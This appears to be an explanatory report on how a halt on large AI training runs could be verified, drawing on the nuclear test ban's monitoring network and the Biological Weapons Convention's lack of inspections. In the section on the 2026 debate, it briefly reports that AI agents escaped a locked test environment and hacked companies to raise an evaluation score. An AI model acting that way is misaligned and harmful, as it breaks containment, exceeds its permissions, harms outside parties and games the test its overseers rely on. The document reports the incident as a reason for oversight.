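# Verifying a halt on large AI training runs: lessons from the nuclear test ban and the Biological Weapons Convention

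## What a halt on large training runs is, and what verifying it means

A training halt, also called a moratorium or a pause, is an agreement not to start or continue AI training runs above a stated size. No such agreement exists between states as of December 2026, although the heads of several leading AI companies have argued for a slower pace in the second half of the year, and the UN Secretary-General has asked governments for a common framework on AI risk. Whether rival states could maintain a halt depends heavily on their ability to tell if the other is complying. A government that stops while its rival secretly continues loses ground and gains very little safety, and a government that only suspects its rival of continuing has a reason to continue too.

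Arms control negotiators have worked for decades on how to verify that a forbidden activity has stopped. Their answers have depended on physical details, such as what the activity is, what equipment it needs, and what traces it leaves. For AI, that means starting with how a large model is made.

### How developers make a large model

A modern AI model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training run is the computation that sets them.

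The run usually starts with pre-training. The developer sets the weights to random values and feeds the model an enormous body of text. At each point, the model predicts the next fragment, and the software measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of fragments, the model produces fluent text and has absorbed much of the knowledge in its training data. Pre-training is typically one long computation that takes weeks or months on a single large group of machines, and it is what most people imagine a halt would stop.

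The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as a maths problem or a piece of code, and a person, a test program or another model scores each attempt. The software then adjusts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Developers once used little computing on this stage and now use a great deal. This makes a halt harder to police, because much of the work is generating the attempts, which is the same operation as answering a customer's question.

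That operation is inference, which means running a model to produce outputs without changing its weights. Inference and training mostly use the same hardware. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that believes powerful AI would probably kill everyone if companies built it under current conditions. In the *Summary* of its work on verifying international agreements, MIRI concludes that if states ban large training runs and one of them insists that its chips are only doing inference, the others need some way to check.

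### Chips, clusters and FLOP

An AI chip is a processor that does thousands of calculations at once, mostly multiplying and adding long lists of numbers. One operation on real numbers is a FLOP, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip still commonly used as a unit for counting fleets, performs about 10^15 (a million billion) FLOP a second at its peak, at the precision common in training. One chip is still far too slow to train a large model, so developers wire many thousands into a cluster, where they constantly exchange partial results. A data centre is a building that houses one or more clusters, with the power supply and cooling they need.

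The size of a run follows from a short formula:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each × share of the peak achieved × seconds

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 100,000 H100s about 29 days at 40 per cent of their peak, a plausible figure for a big run. Together the chips would do 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second, and the site would draw something like 150 megawatts. The same run would take about nine and a half months with a tenth of the chips, and some 8,000 years with a single H100.

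Total FLOP has become the usual stand-in for how capable a model will be, partly because bigger runs have generally produced better models. Developers have spent a lot of money on that belief. According to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN's independent Scientific Advisory Board, the computing used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, an increase of about a millionfold.

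The other reason to limit computing power is that the alternatives are worse. Ideally a halt would ban dangerous models without restricting computation, but researchers cannot yet read a model's inner workings well enough to prove anything about them to a suspicious outsider. Data and algorithms are easy to copy. Chips are physical objects, only a small number of companies own enough of them for frontier work, and TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, according to the board. A verifier can count chips and estimate the size of a run before it ends, whereas a finished model can be tested only after training.

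MIRI calls this proxy useful but imperfect. It gets less accurate over time because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so a run of fixed size yields a more capable model each year. This makes it hard to choose the compute threshold, the total FLOP above which a run is banned.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Suppose a halt is in force, and an electricity meter shows a data centre drawing 150 megawatts around the clock. Reading the meter is monitoring, which means collecting evidence. Verification is judging compliance, in this case deciding whether the site is training a banned model or serving ten million customers. If the site is judged to be training a banned model, other governments may enforce the halt by protesting, imposing sanctions or cutting off chip supplies.

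The three can fail separately. A regime might have excellent meters but nobody with the authority to rule on what they show, or a clear ruling that no government is willing to act on. Checking and enforcement can overlap, though. A supplier can withhold chips, and could in principle design them not to run certain work, so the same hardware might both check a rule and impose it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board counts this among the reasons to focus verification on computing, but notes that it also makes chips contested, since some countries already restrict their export.

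Verification involves a prover, whose conduct is in question, and a verifier, who checks it. Two rival states would each play both roles. The prover wants to show that it is complying while revealing as little as possible about its models, customers or military work, and the verifier has no reason to trust records or instruments that the prover controls. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, a hardware firm that builds verification equipment and so has a stake in the idea, gives examples of claims a prover might need to support, such as that a given set of chips is doing only inference, or that a training run is using code and data that both sides agreed on.

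Claims like these concern chips that the verifier already knows about. Verifying a halt also means establishing that no run above the threshold is going on anywhere in the country. A prover can open every data centre on its list to inspectors without showing that the list is complete. The report therefore covers declared sites, which a state has reported, separately from undeclared ones.

Experts disagree about how well such checks could work between hostile governments. MIRI thinks inspectors could begin counting chips and setting up cameras almost immediately if states agreed to let them in. The prospects for building the checks into the chips themselves are less certain. Expert estimates collected by the UN Scientific Advisory Board range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to completely impossible.

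### How large, how surely, how soon

The goal of "detecting cheating" is vague until someone specifies how large a breach the regime must catch, how reliably, and how soon.

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It plans its checks around 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, and aims to detect a loss of separated plutonium within about a month. Governments have not agreed on equivalent numbers for AI.

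The detection threshold (the smallest violation that monitoring can reliably pick up) must be below the smallest violation that would matter. A system that catches only runs ten times over the limit may be good enough if a run slightly over it gives a state little advantage, but not if a modest run with clever methods can match last year's largest.

On certainty, a simple bet shows what is at stake. Let G be what a state expects to gain by completing a banned run unnoticed, L what it expects to lose if others catch it in time, and p the chance that they do. Cheating is a losing bet when

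p × L > (1 − p) × G, that is, when p > G / (G + L)

If a state's gain from cheating (G) equals its loss from being caught (L), the verifier needs a probability of detection (p) above 50 per cent to deter it. If the state values the gain at nine times the loss, p must exceed 90 per cent. Verification determines p and enforcement determines L, so harsh penalties can make up for weak detection, but only to a point, because a government that believes advanced AI will decide the balance of power may put G almost arbitrarily high. Real governments don't calculate this neatly, but the general relationship holds.

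Verifying a halt with certainty requires avoiding false accusations as well as catching breaches. A system that checks 1,000 data centres a year and wrongly flags 1% of compliant sites would produce about ten false alarms annually. If there were one real violation and the system caught it, ten of its eleven alarms would still be false, and the government responsible could plausibly claim that its case was another mistake.

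Timing may be the hardest of the three for AI. The 10^26 FLOP run in the example above took a month. Copies of the resulting weights fit on a handful of drives, and no inspector can be sure of having found them all. A verifier who learns of the run a year later can punish it but probably can't undo it. But a cheat who uses a tenth of the chips to stay inconspicuous needs ten times as long, which gives the verifier more time to notice.

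### The argument over slowing AI in 2026

The current debate intensified after an accident that OpenAI revealed on 21 July 2026. Its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, as saying afterwards that the world "may have to pace the rate of AI development".

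A week later, employees of the leading labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signers on the first day (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison 2026). They asked Washington to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*). The letter left the decision to use these tools for later. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described them as something for slowing AI "if it ever becomes necessary". Verification is a large part of what such tools would have to provide.

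In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further, arguing that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that the OpenAI incident could have been catastrophic with more capable agents. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company with an employee's access, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments to the extent that their compliance can be verified. He called the evaluators the key to making commitments verifiable and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. That model is sensible for a company under its own country's law, but it is less useful between states, because the Chinese government has no obvious reason to trust evaluators inside an American firm, nor the American government to trust evaluators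 inside a Chinese one.

Amodei was proposing something short of a halt. His follow-up of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible. The first reason is largely a claim about verification, since a halt would not give anyone the lead if each side could reliably see that the other had stopped. The other two reasons would stand even if verification were perfect.

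The same essay disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei proposed legislation with a wait of 60 to 90 days. He considered six weeks a substantial sacrifice because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. If he is right about those gaps, a verifier who needed half a year to detect a banned run could find it only after another developer had taken the lead.

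Governments have moved more cautiously. On 29 September six AI firms signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes as voluntary. Washington has also taken steps towards an incident hotline with China. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). His proposals were for managing risk and did not include a halt.

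Opposition comes from several directions. The heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they regulate, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026) reports that Sacks had argued in September that product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline AI companies. Amodei answers that liability should stay but cannot ensure safety on its own. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares Sacks's suspicion of motive, but he wants regulation and doubts that the company winning the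 race should design it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even the best practice that Anthropic holds up for others to match "woefully inadequate".

The objection about regulatory capture also has some force against a halt. A ban on runs above a given size leaves small developers alone, which weakens the usual complaint about compliance costs. But it also preserves the lead of whoever has already trained the strongest model. A state that was behind would therefore want either compensation or very good evidence that the leader had stopped.

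### Why these two treaties

Supporters of AI verification, including Amodo, like to cite nuclear arms control, which is a more encouraging precedent than biological arms control. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, and its negotiators built it around a worldwide network of sensors. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but has no sensors, inspectorate or routine way of checking compliance. Large training runs have something in common with both nuclear tests and biological weapons work. They need big, power-hungry sites that are hard to hide, but what happens inside can look much like ordinary business, as laboratory work can. Comparing the two treaties helps show which features of an activity let outsiders check a ban on it, and what happens to a ban when they can't.

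## How the nuclear test ban is monitored

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions of any size, still has no legal force thirty years after negotiators finished it. It takes effect only when 44 named states, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors at the time of the negotiations, have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from the German foreign policy institute SWP, lists the nine states. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but did not ratify. Russia ratified, then withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the position of the United States.

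The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna has built most of the monitoring system and runs it provisionally. Of 337 planned facilities, 307 were certified and operating in February (CTBTO, 2026), but the treaty's procedures for following up a suspicious signal are not yet in effect.

### What the stations measure

An underground nuclear test shakes the ground, and one in the sea or the air sends out pressure waves. Any of these tests may also release radioactive material. *A new era of nuclear test verification* (Auer and Prior, 2014) describes the monitoring network, which has a type of station for each effect.

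Monitoring relies mainly on the 170 seismic stations, because a state that wanted to hide a test would hold it underground. Fifty primary stations send data to Vienna continuously. The other 120 send data on request, to help locate and time an event that the primary stations have detected. Some stations have a single instrument and others have an array of dozens, spread over several square kilometres or more. Combining the signals from an array cancels out some of the random background shaking, so 16 instruments can in theory detect a signal a quarter as strong as one instrument needs. Kitov (2026) points out in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* that the gain is smaller in practice.

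Seismologists also have to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, which produces strong compressional waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces relatively strong shear waves. The ratio of compressional to shear waves distinguishes the two well when many stations record an event clearly, but poorly when a single station records it faintly.

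Only 11 stations monitor the oceans, because sound travels extremely well underwater. Sound moves more slowly in a layer about a kilometre down than in the water above or below it, so waves that stray out of the layer bend back into it. Six stations have underwater microphones in that layer, and the one off Chile has picked up seismic surveys near Japan. The other five use coastal seismometers, which are less sensitive. CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired* announced that a recent repair had given the network full ocean coverage for the first time.

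Sixty infrasound stations measure air pressure waves too low in frequency for people to hear. When a meteor exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia in 2013, 20 of them recorded it, and the waves went round the Earth twice. Infrasound monitoring overlaps with seismic monitoring, since a buried explosion can shake a mountain hard enough to make infrasound.

Seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations cannot prove that an explosion was nuclear, because a large enough chemical explosion produces the same waves. That proof has to come from 80 radionuclide stations and 16 laboratories. Each station pumps air through a filter for up to a day, then measures the radiation from what the filter caught. Most of the debris from a buried test stays underground, but xenon, a gas that barely reacts with anything, can leak out through cracks. Half of the stations are due to have equipment for detecting it.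 The relevant xenon isotopes have half-lives of between nine hours and 12 days, so the evidence fades quickly.

Nuclear reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon. Analysts compare the proportions of xenon isotopes, which are different after a nuclear explosion, and use weather records to work out where the air came from. Six makers of medical isotopes have promised to cut their emissions and share information about them, which makes a real test easier to spot.

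### From signal to bulletin

About 90 per cent of stations send their data by satellite to the International Data Centre in Vienna within 30 seconds. The software there first looks for signals. For each seismic station, it keeps a short-term and a long-term running average of ground movement, and flags a detection when the short-term average rises far enough above the long-term one.

The software then works out what caused the detections. Waves from one event reach near stations before far ones, so the arrival times fit only certain combinations of place and time. The software searches for a combination that explains the arrivals at several stations, and repeats the search as slower waves come in. Analysts check the events it suggests, discard some and add others that it missed. Kitov reports that about 60 per cent of the events in the final list began as the software's suggestions. The list,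 called the Reviewed Event Bulletin, comes out daily and typically has more than 100 entries, mostly earthquakes. Radionuclide results take longer, arriving about three days after a station finishes collecting a sample.

Every state that has signed the treaty can get both the bulletins and the raw data. *The CTBT at 25 and Beyond* (Giovannini, 2021) quotes Tibor Tóth, a former head of the CTBTO, who said the system's credibility came partly from this equal access. A government with no satellites or seismologists of its own can get the same recordings as the United States or China, so it doesn't have to rely on either country's account of them.

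According to Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, the treaty's protocol leaves the final judgement about an event to the member states and makes no provision for calculating how big an explosion was. This keeps the CTBTO out of political fights, but it also means that no neutral body decides whether a state has cheated.

The monitoring system is provisional because the treaty has not taken effect, so states send in their data voluntarily. A 2020 US government report accused China of frequently blocking data from its stations (Ford 2026, *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*). According to Giovannini, the CTBTO can't change the network's design until the treaty takes effect. The negotiators left out satellite images because they were too expensive at the time, though they are now cheap. The network has cost close to $1 billion, against early estimates of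 about $80 million.

### Three inspections or seven

Sensors can identify a suspicious site, but sometimes only inspectors on the ground can find out what happened there. The United States and the Soviet Union argued for years about on-site inspections, and their disagreement helped defeat an earlier attempt at a complete ban.

By early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in principle on a ban that included a fixed number of inspections each year. The Americans had lowered their request from 20 to seven, and the Soviets offered two or three. Nikita Khrushchev believed that American negotiators had hinted they would accept his number, but President Kennedy replied that this was a misunderstanding. The Soviets saw inspections as an opportunity for spying, and the Kennedy administration had to get a treaty through a sceptical Senate.

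The difference between three and seven visits may have mattered little. Suppose seismologists could not explain 70 tremors a year in the Soviet Union, one of which was a secret test, and inspectors chose which to visit at random. Seven visits would have a 10 per cent chance of including the test, and three visits about 4 per cent. Deterring a state with as much to lose as to gain would take a 50 per cent chance, which seven visits would reach only if there were 14 or fewer unexplained tremors. Real inspectors would choose better than at random, and the figure of 70 is only an illustration, but the example shows why using better seismology to reduce the number of unexplained tremors was worth more than a few extra visits.

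Neither side gave way, so in August 1963 they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could monitor the other from outside, but not underground. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons (the force of 150,000 tons of TNT). Mutual suspicion kept it from taking effect until 1990, and SWP estimates that each country carried out about 300 more underground tests in the meantime.

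### The inspection rules of 1996

The 1996 treaty sets no annual quota for inspections. Under Article IV, any member state can request one using data from the monitoring network, evidence from its own satellites and sensors, or both, provided it gathered its own evidence lawfully. The request goes to an Executive Council of 51 member states, which has 96 hours to decide. At least 30 must vote in favour, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

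If the council approves an inspection, the accused state can't refuse it. Inspectors must arrive within six days of the request. They may search a single area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, no more than 50 kilometres across in any direction, for up to 60 days. The council can extend the search by up to 70 days, and must separately approve any drilling. The state can shield sensitive equipment unrelated to the inspection, but must make a reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in some other way.

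Inspectors would look for aftershocks, disturbed ground and radioactive traces such as argon-37, which forms when neutrons from the explosion hit calcium in the rock. Argon-37 has a half-life of 35 days, and Auer and Prior note that no technology measures it sensitively enough for the worldwide network to use. An inspection could therefore find evidence that the network can't, if the inspectors arrived within a few months.

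None of this is available today. The council and its formal procedure for asking another state to explain an event will exist only once the treaty is in force. The CTBTO still rehearses inspections, and about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in a mock one in Namibia in November 2026, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026).

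### How the network has performed

North Korea is the only country known for certain to have tested nuclear weapons this century, and the network detected all six of its tests. Auer and Prior give the details of the first three:

| Test | Magnitude | Seismic stations that detected it | Radioactive gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 4.1 | 22 | Traces in Canada |
| May 2009 | 4.5 | 59 | None |
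| February 2013 | 4.9 | 94 | Traces in Japan and Russia, seven to eight weeks later |

North Korea's two tests in 2016 and one in 2017 registered magnitudes of about 4.9, 5.1 and 6.1. Member states received the first data on its 2013 test in little more than an hour, before North Korea announced it, and analysts narrowed the location to about 180 square kilometres. An inspection could have covered an area five times that size. Monitoring has been much less dependable at proving that an explosion was nuclear than at detecting the explosion. This hardly mattered for these tests, because North Korea announced them.

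The network can also clear a country of suspicion. Two tremors in northern Iran in late 2024 prompted claims on social media that Iran had tested a bomb. The Kurdish outlet Rudaw reported that Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, rejected the claims.

Floyd puts the network's detection threshold at about 500 tons of TNT, which he says is roughly 3 per cent of the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The negotiators had aimed for 1,000 tons. The threshold varies from place to place, and it is lower where seismologists have recordings of earlier explosions. They compare the waveform of a new signal with the old recording, and can recognise a match even when the new signal is partly buried in noise. Kitov says this can lower the threshold about tenfold. At known test sites it may reach a few tons, according to a 2020 report from a centre at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, cited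 in Liang's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026). The method works only near the site of an earlier recorded event, so it helps much less if the tester moves somewhere new.

Whether 500 tons is good enough depends on what a state could learn from a smaller test. Liang quotes a 2012 US National Academy of Sciences study, which found that explosions under 100 tons could help with safety checks and with simple low-yield weapons. With explosions of 100 to 1,000 tons, a state could work on improving the device that sets off a larger bomb. An established nuclear power would gain more from this than a beginner, since it already has designs to improve.

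### The Lop Nur accusation

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had secretly tested nuclear weapons, including once on 22 June 2020. He said China was preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons and had hidden its work through decoupling, setting off the device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. The United States had voiced suspicions about China's test site at Lop Nur, in Xinjiang, since 2019. Liang describes the speech as the first time the United States had directly accused China of breaking its obligations under the treaty.

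China called the charge "completely groundless" and said the United States was inventing an excuse to restart its own tests. President Trump had announced the previous October that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries.

The CTBTO said on the day of the speech that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. He saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion" (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). The CTBTO then added that its network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 GMT. Both were far below 500 tons, and it could not tell what had caused them.

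The CTBTO's two statements are compatible, since a tremor too small to identify is not evidence of a test. But Osugi finds it unclear why the organisation waited more than ten days to mention the events. Someone who read only the first statement could have concluded that the network had recorded nothing.

NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, examined the signal independently. It found strong compressional waves relative to shear waves, as an explosion would produce. But natural earthquakes can look the same when only one good station has recorded them, and NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute a test.

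Satellite images did not help much either. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Rodgers and Bermudez compared pictures of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020. They saw no significant change, but the site is large, and a test inside an existing tunnel might leave nothing visible from above. Kitov re-examined the network's recordings for 21 to 23 June with the matching technique and found 30 small events in the region that the software had listed automatically, 12 of them on 22 June. Most came during working hours and at spots with a history of activity, which suggests mining and other industry. Kitov did not identify any as a test.

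Location is a particular problem for the American case. Floyd's coordinates put the two events more than 100 kilometres from the Lop Nur test site and about 59 kilometres from each other. SWP places the source directly beneath the site and argues that the double signal fits an explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity. Because a cavity collapses where the explosion happened, SWP can be right only if the coordinates are badly wrong. They might be, since NORSAR warns that nobody can fix the position precisely from so little data, but in that case the data also can't show that the signal came from Lop Nur.

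The best argument for the accusation is that the US government may have evidence it has not made public. Ford, who once held DiNanno's job, finds the accusation highly credible because officials described preparations and several tests, which seismometers could not have detected. Yeaw declined to say whether there was further intelligence. SWP calls the evidence inconclusive but thinks governments should take it seriously, partly because China has offered no convincing alternative explanation. In October, the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) reported that nobody had independently confirmed the accusation. The public evidence is consistent with either a small test or an ordinary earthquake, and other governments cannot check any evidence that remains secret.

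### How big could it have been?

Seismologists estimate the size of an underground explosion from its magnitude, using a formula fitted to past tests. One published version for hard rock is

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

It fits Lop Nur's history reasonably well. Waldhauser et al. give magnitudes of about 4.5 to 6.5 for past tests there of roughly 1 to 650 kilotons, and the formula gives 4.45 and 6.56. For the 2020 event:

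log₁₀(yield) = (2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75 = −2.27, so the yield is about 0.0054 kilotons, or 5 tons

This yield estimate is uncertain, partly because the smallest test used in the fit was nearly 200 times larger. A magnitude from one station could also easily be off by 0.3, which would put the yield anywhere from 2 to 14 tons. With a slope of 0.9 instead of 0.75, the estimate would be 13 tons. Experts' estimates are roughly similar. NORSAR estimated 3 to 15 tons, Yeaw estimated about 10 tons for a nuclear device, and Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, told Brumfiel that it might be "tens of tons".

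All of these assume that the device was packed tightly in rock. In a large enough cavity, most of the energy goes into raising the pressure of the gas around the device, and much less of it shakes the rock. The Academy's study found that the strongest recorded effect cut the apparent size of a test by a factor of 70, in a salt dome. For hard rock it estimated 20 to 40. Kitov gives 5 to 10 for long, tunnel-like spaces, based on chemical explosions. Multiplying the apparent yield by these factors gives the size that a test could have been, in tons:

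| Apparent yield | Tunnel (5–10) | Cavity in rock (20–40) | Cavity in salt (70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15–30 | 60–120 | 210 |
| 5 | 25–50 | 100–200 | 350 |
| 10 | 50–100 | 200–400 | 700 |
| 15 | 75–150 | 300–600 | 1,050 |

So the same faint signal could come from a blast of 15 tons or one of 1,000. The estimate depends heavily on the type of rock, and the sources disagree about the rock at Lop Nur. Rodgers and Bermudez say the site's salt lake makes it suitable for decoupling, whereas Liang says China's past tests there were in granite and other rock. If Liang is right about where a secret test would take place, the last column probably does not apply.

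A cavity is also hard to make. Kitov estimates that hiding a one-kiloton test takes a cavity about 20 metres in radius. The testers would have to dig out some 33,000 cubic metres of rock, weighing nearly 90,000 tons, and dispose of it without attracting attention. A 200-ton test would need about a fifth of that. Gas may also escape through cracks in hard rock and reveal a test that the seismometers missed. Nobody has reported radioactive traces from June 2020, but this proves little, since none were reported from North Korea's much larger 2009 test either.

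### What an inspection could have settled

If the treaty had been in force in 2020, the United States could have asked for an inspection that summer, when argon-37 might still have been in the ground. By the time DiNanno spoke, the amount of any argon-37 would have halved nearly 60 times, leaving nothing to measure.

Even a prompt request for an inspection would have faced difficulties. Washington would have had to persuade 30 governments with one station's faint recording, or show them intelligence it preferred to keep secret. It would also have had to choose where to look, because an inspection area can be no more than 50 kilometres across and the two reported locations are too far apart to fit in one. An area drawn around either location would have left out the test site.

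Countries can take smaller steps before the treaty takes effect. Rusten (2026) proposes in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* that the nuclear powers let one another place neutron detectors at their test sites. The detectors could show whether an experiment had set off a chain reaction. The head of the US nuclear weapons agency made a similar offer in 2023. The Biden administration also invited observers from the other four established nuclear powers to the American test site in Nevada. SWP reports that China and Russia declined.

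## How the biological weapons ban works without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention has no equivalent of the test ban's sensor network or its rules for on-site inspection. It took effect in March 1975, three years after it opened for signature, and by mid-2025 it had 189 member states. A four-person UN office in Geneva supports them, and the treaty's annual budget is about $2 million.

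### A ban defined by purpose

Article I forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs and toxins (poisons that living things make) "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It also forbids weapons and equipment designed to use them in war. The article lists no banned germs and sets no maximum quantity. Arms control specialists call this reliance on purpose the general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026), one of Richard Guthrie's reports from the Geneva meetings, explains it as a ban on everything relevant to the convention unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and amounts that fit that purpose.

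A fermenter is a steel tank in which microbes grow in warm nutrient broth. A factory can legally use one to grow *Bacillus thuringiensis*, which farmers spray on crops to kill caterpillars, or the close relative that causes anthrax, if it is making a vaccine. Growing the anthrax bacteria in the same tank breaks the treaty if the operator means to put them in bombs.

A large quantity of an agent can be evidence of a weapons purpose, since nobody needs ten tonnes of anthrax spores for medicine. But a small quantity doesn't show that the purpose is peaceful, because weapons programmes also begin with research on small samples.

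This wording never goes out of date. Guthrie notes that it covers germs nobody has discovered yet, and many analysts credit it with keeping the treaty relevant through fifty years of biotechnology. But an inspector would have to judge what people intend as well as what they have.

Article II gave members nine months to destroy their stocks or turn them to peaceful use, but the treaty did not assign anyone to check that they had. Britain's first draft, in 1969, would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate reports that a state had used biological weapons. The Soviet draft of 1971 left this out. The United States accepted the weaker text. It had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because it saw little military value in them.

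### Consultation, complaints and declarations

A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations under Article V, and since 1986 any member has been able to call a formal meeting of all members. A member can also complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. The Council may then investigate, and the convention's members have promised to cooperate, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation.

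Members have held formal consultations twice. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of dropping *Thrips palmi*, a crop-eating insect, from a plane that flew over the island in October 1996. The United States replied that the pilot had released smoke so that a nearby Cuban airliner could see him. The members met in August, and in December the chairman reported that the case was too technically complex, and too much time had passed, to reach a definite conclusion. The treaty had no inspectors who could have examined the plane or sampled the fields while the evidence was fresh.

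Russia called the other meeting in 2022, a few months after invading Ukraine, alleging that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. The members again failed to agree on a conclusion. Russia then made the first complaint to the Security Council in the treaty's history, and proposed that a commission of all 15 Council members investigate. On 2 November, only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) describes Russia's statements about these laboratories as a years-long disinformation campaign. If so, the absence of inspectors helped Russia, because no neutral body could visit the laboratories and clear Ukraine.

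The only regular source of information is a set of annual declarations, called confidence-building measures, which members agreed on in 1986 and expanded in 1991. Each state is supposed to report its high-security laboratories, biological defence programmes, vaccine factories, unusual outbreaks of disease and any past weapons work. About 70 states a year filed declarations around 2010, and roughly 100 do now, a little over half the membership. Members still disagree on whether filing is mandatory.

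Some declarations are missing for innocent reasons. Bhutan told the other members in August 2025 that small states lack staff more than goodwill, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). But even a complete set would do little to show whether members comply. Nobody has the right to check a declaration against the laboratory it describes, many governments do not publish theirs, and members say that the declarations can encourage compliance but were never designed to assess it. The Soviet Union, for example, filed declarations from 1987 while it was running the largest biological weapons programme in history.

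### Seventeen years of Soviet cheating

The Soviet Union was one of three governments, with Britain and the United States, that kept the treaty's official documents, but it broke the treaty from the start. In 1973 and 1974, after signing, it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially developed vaccines and medicines. Alongside the military's own laboratories, Biopreparat worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases as weapons. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later estimated that more than 60,000 people worked in the whole programme at its peak. A plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which operated behind a civilian company that made farming products, had ten 20,000-litre fermenters. Alibek said that in wartime it could have produced 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in less than a year.

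An anthrax outbreak that began in early April 1979 killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The authorities blamed infected meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. Western intelligence agencies suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city. The United States raised the matter publicly in March 1980, during the convention's first review conference. Moscow continued to blame meat for more than a decade. In 1988 it sent doctors to the United States to present this explanation, and they persuaded some American scientists.

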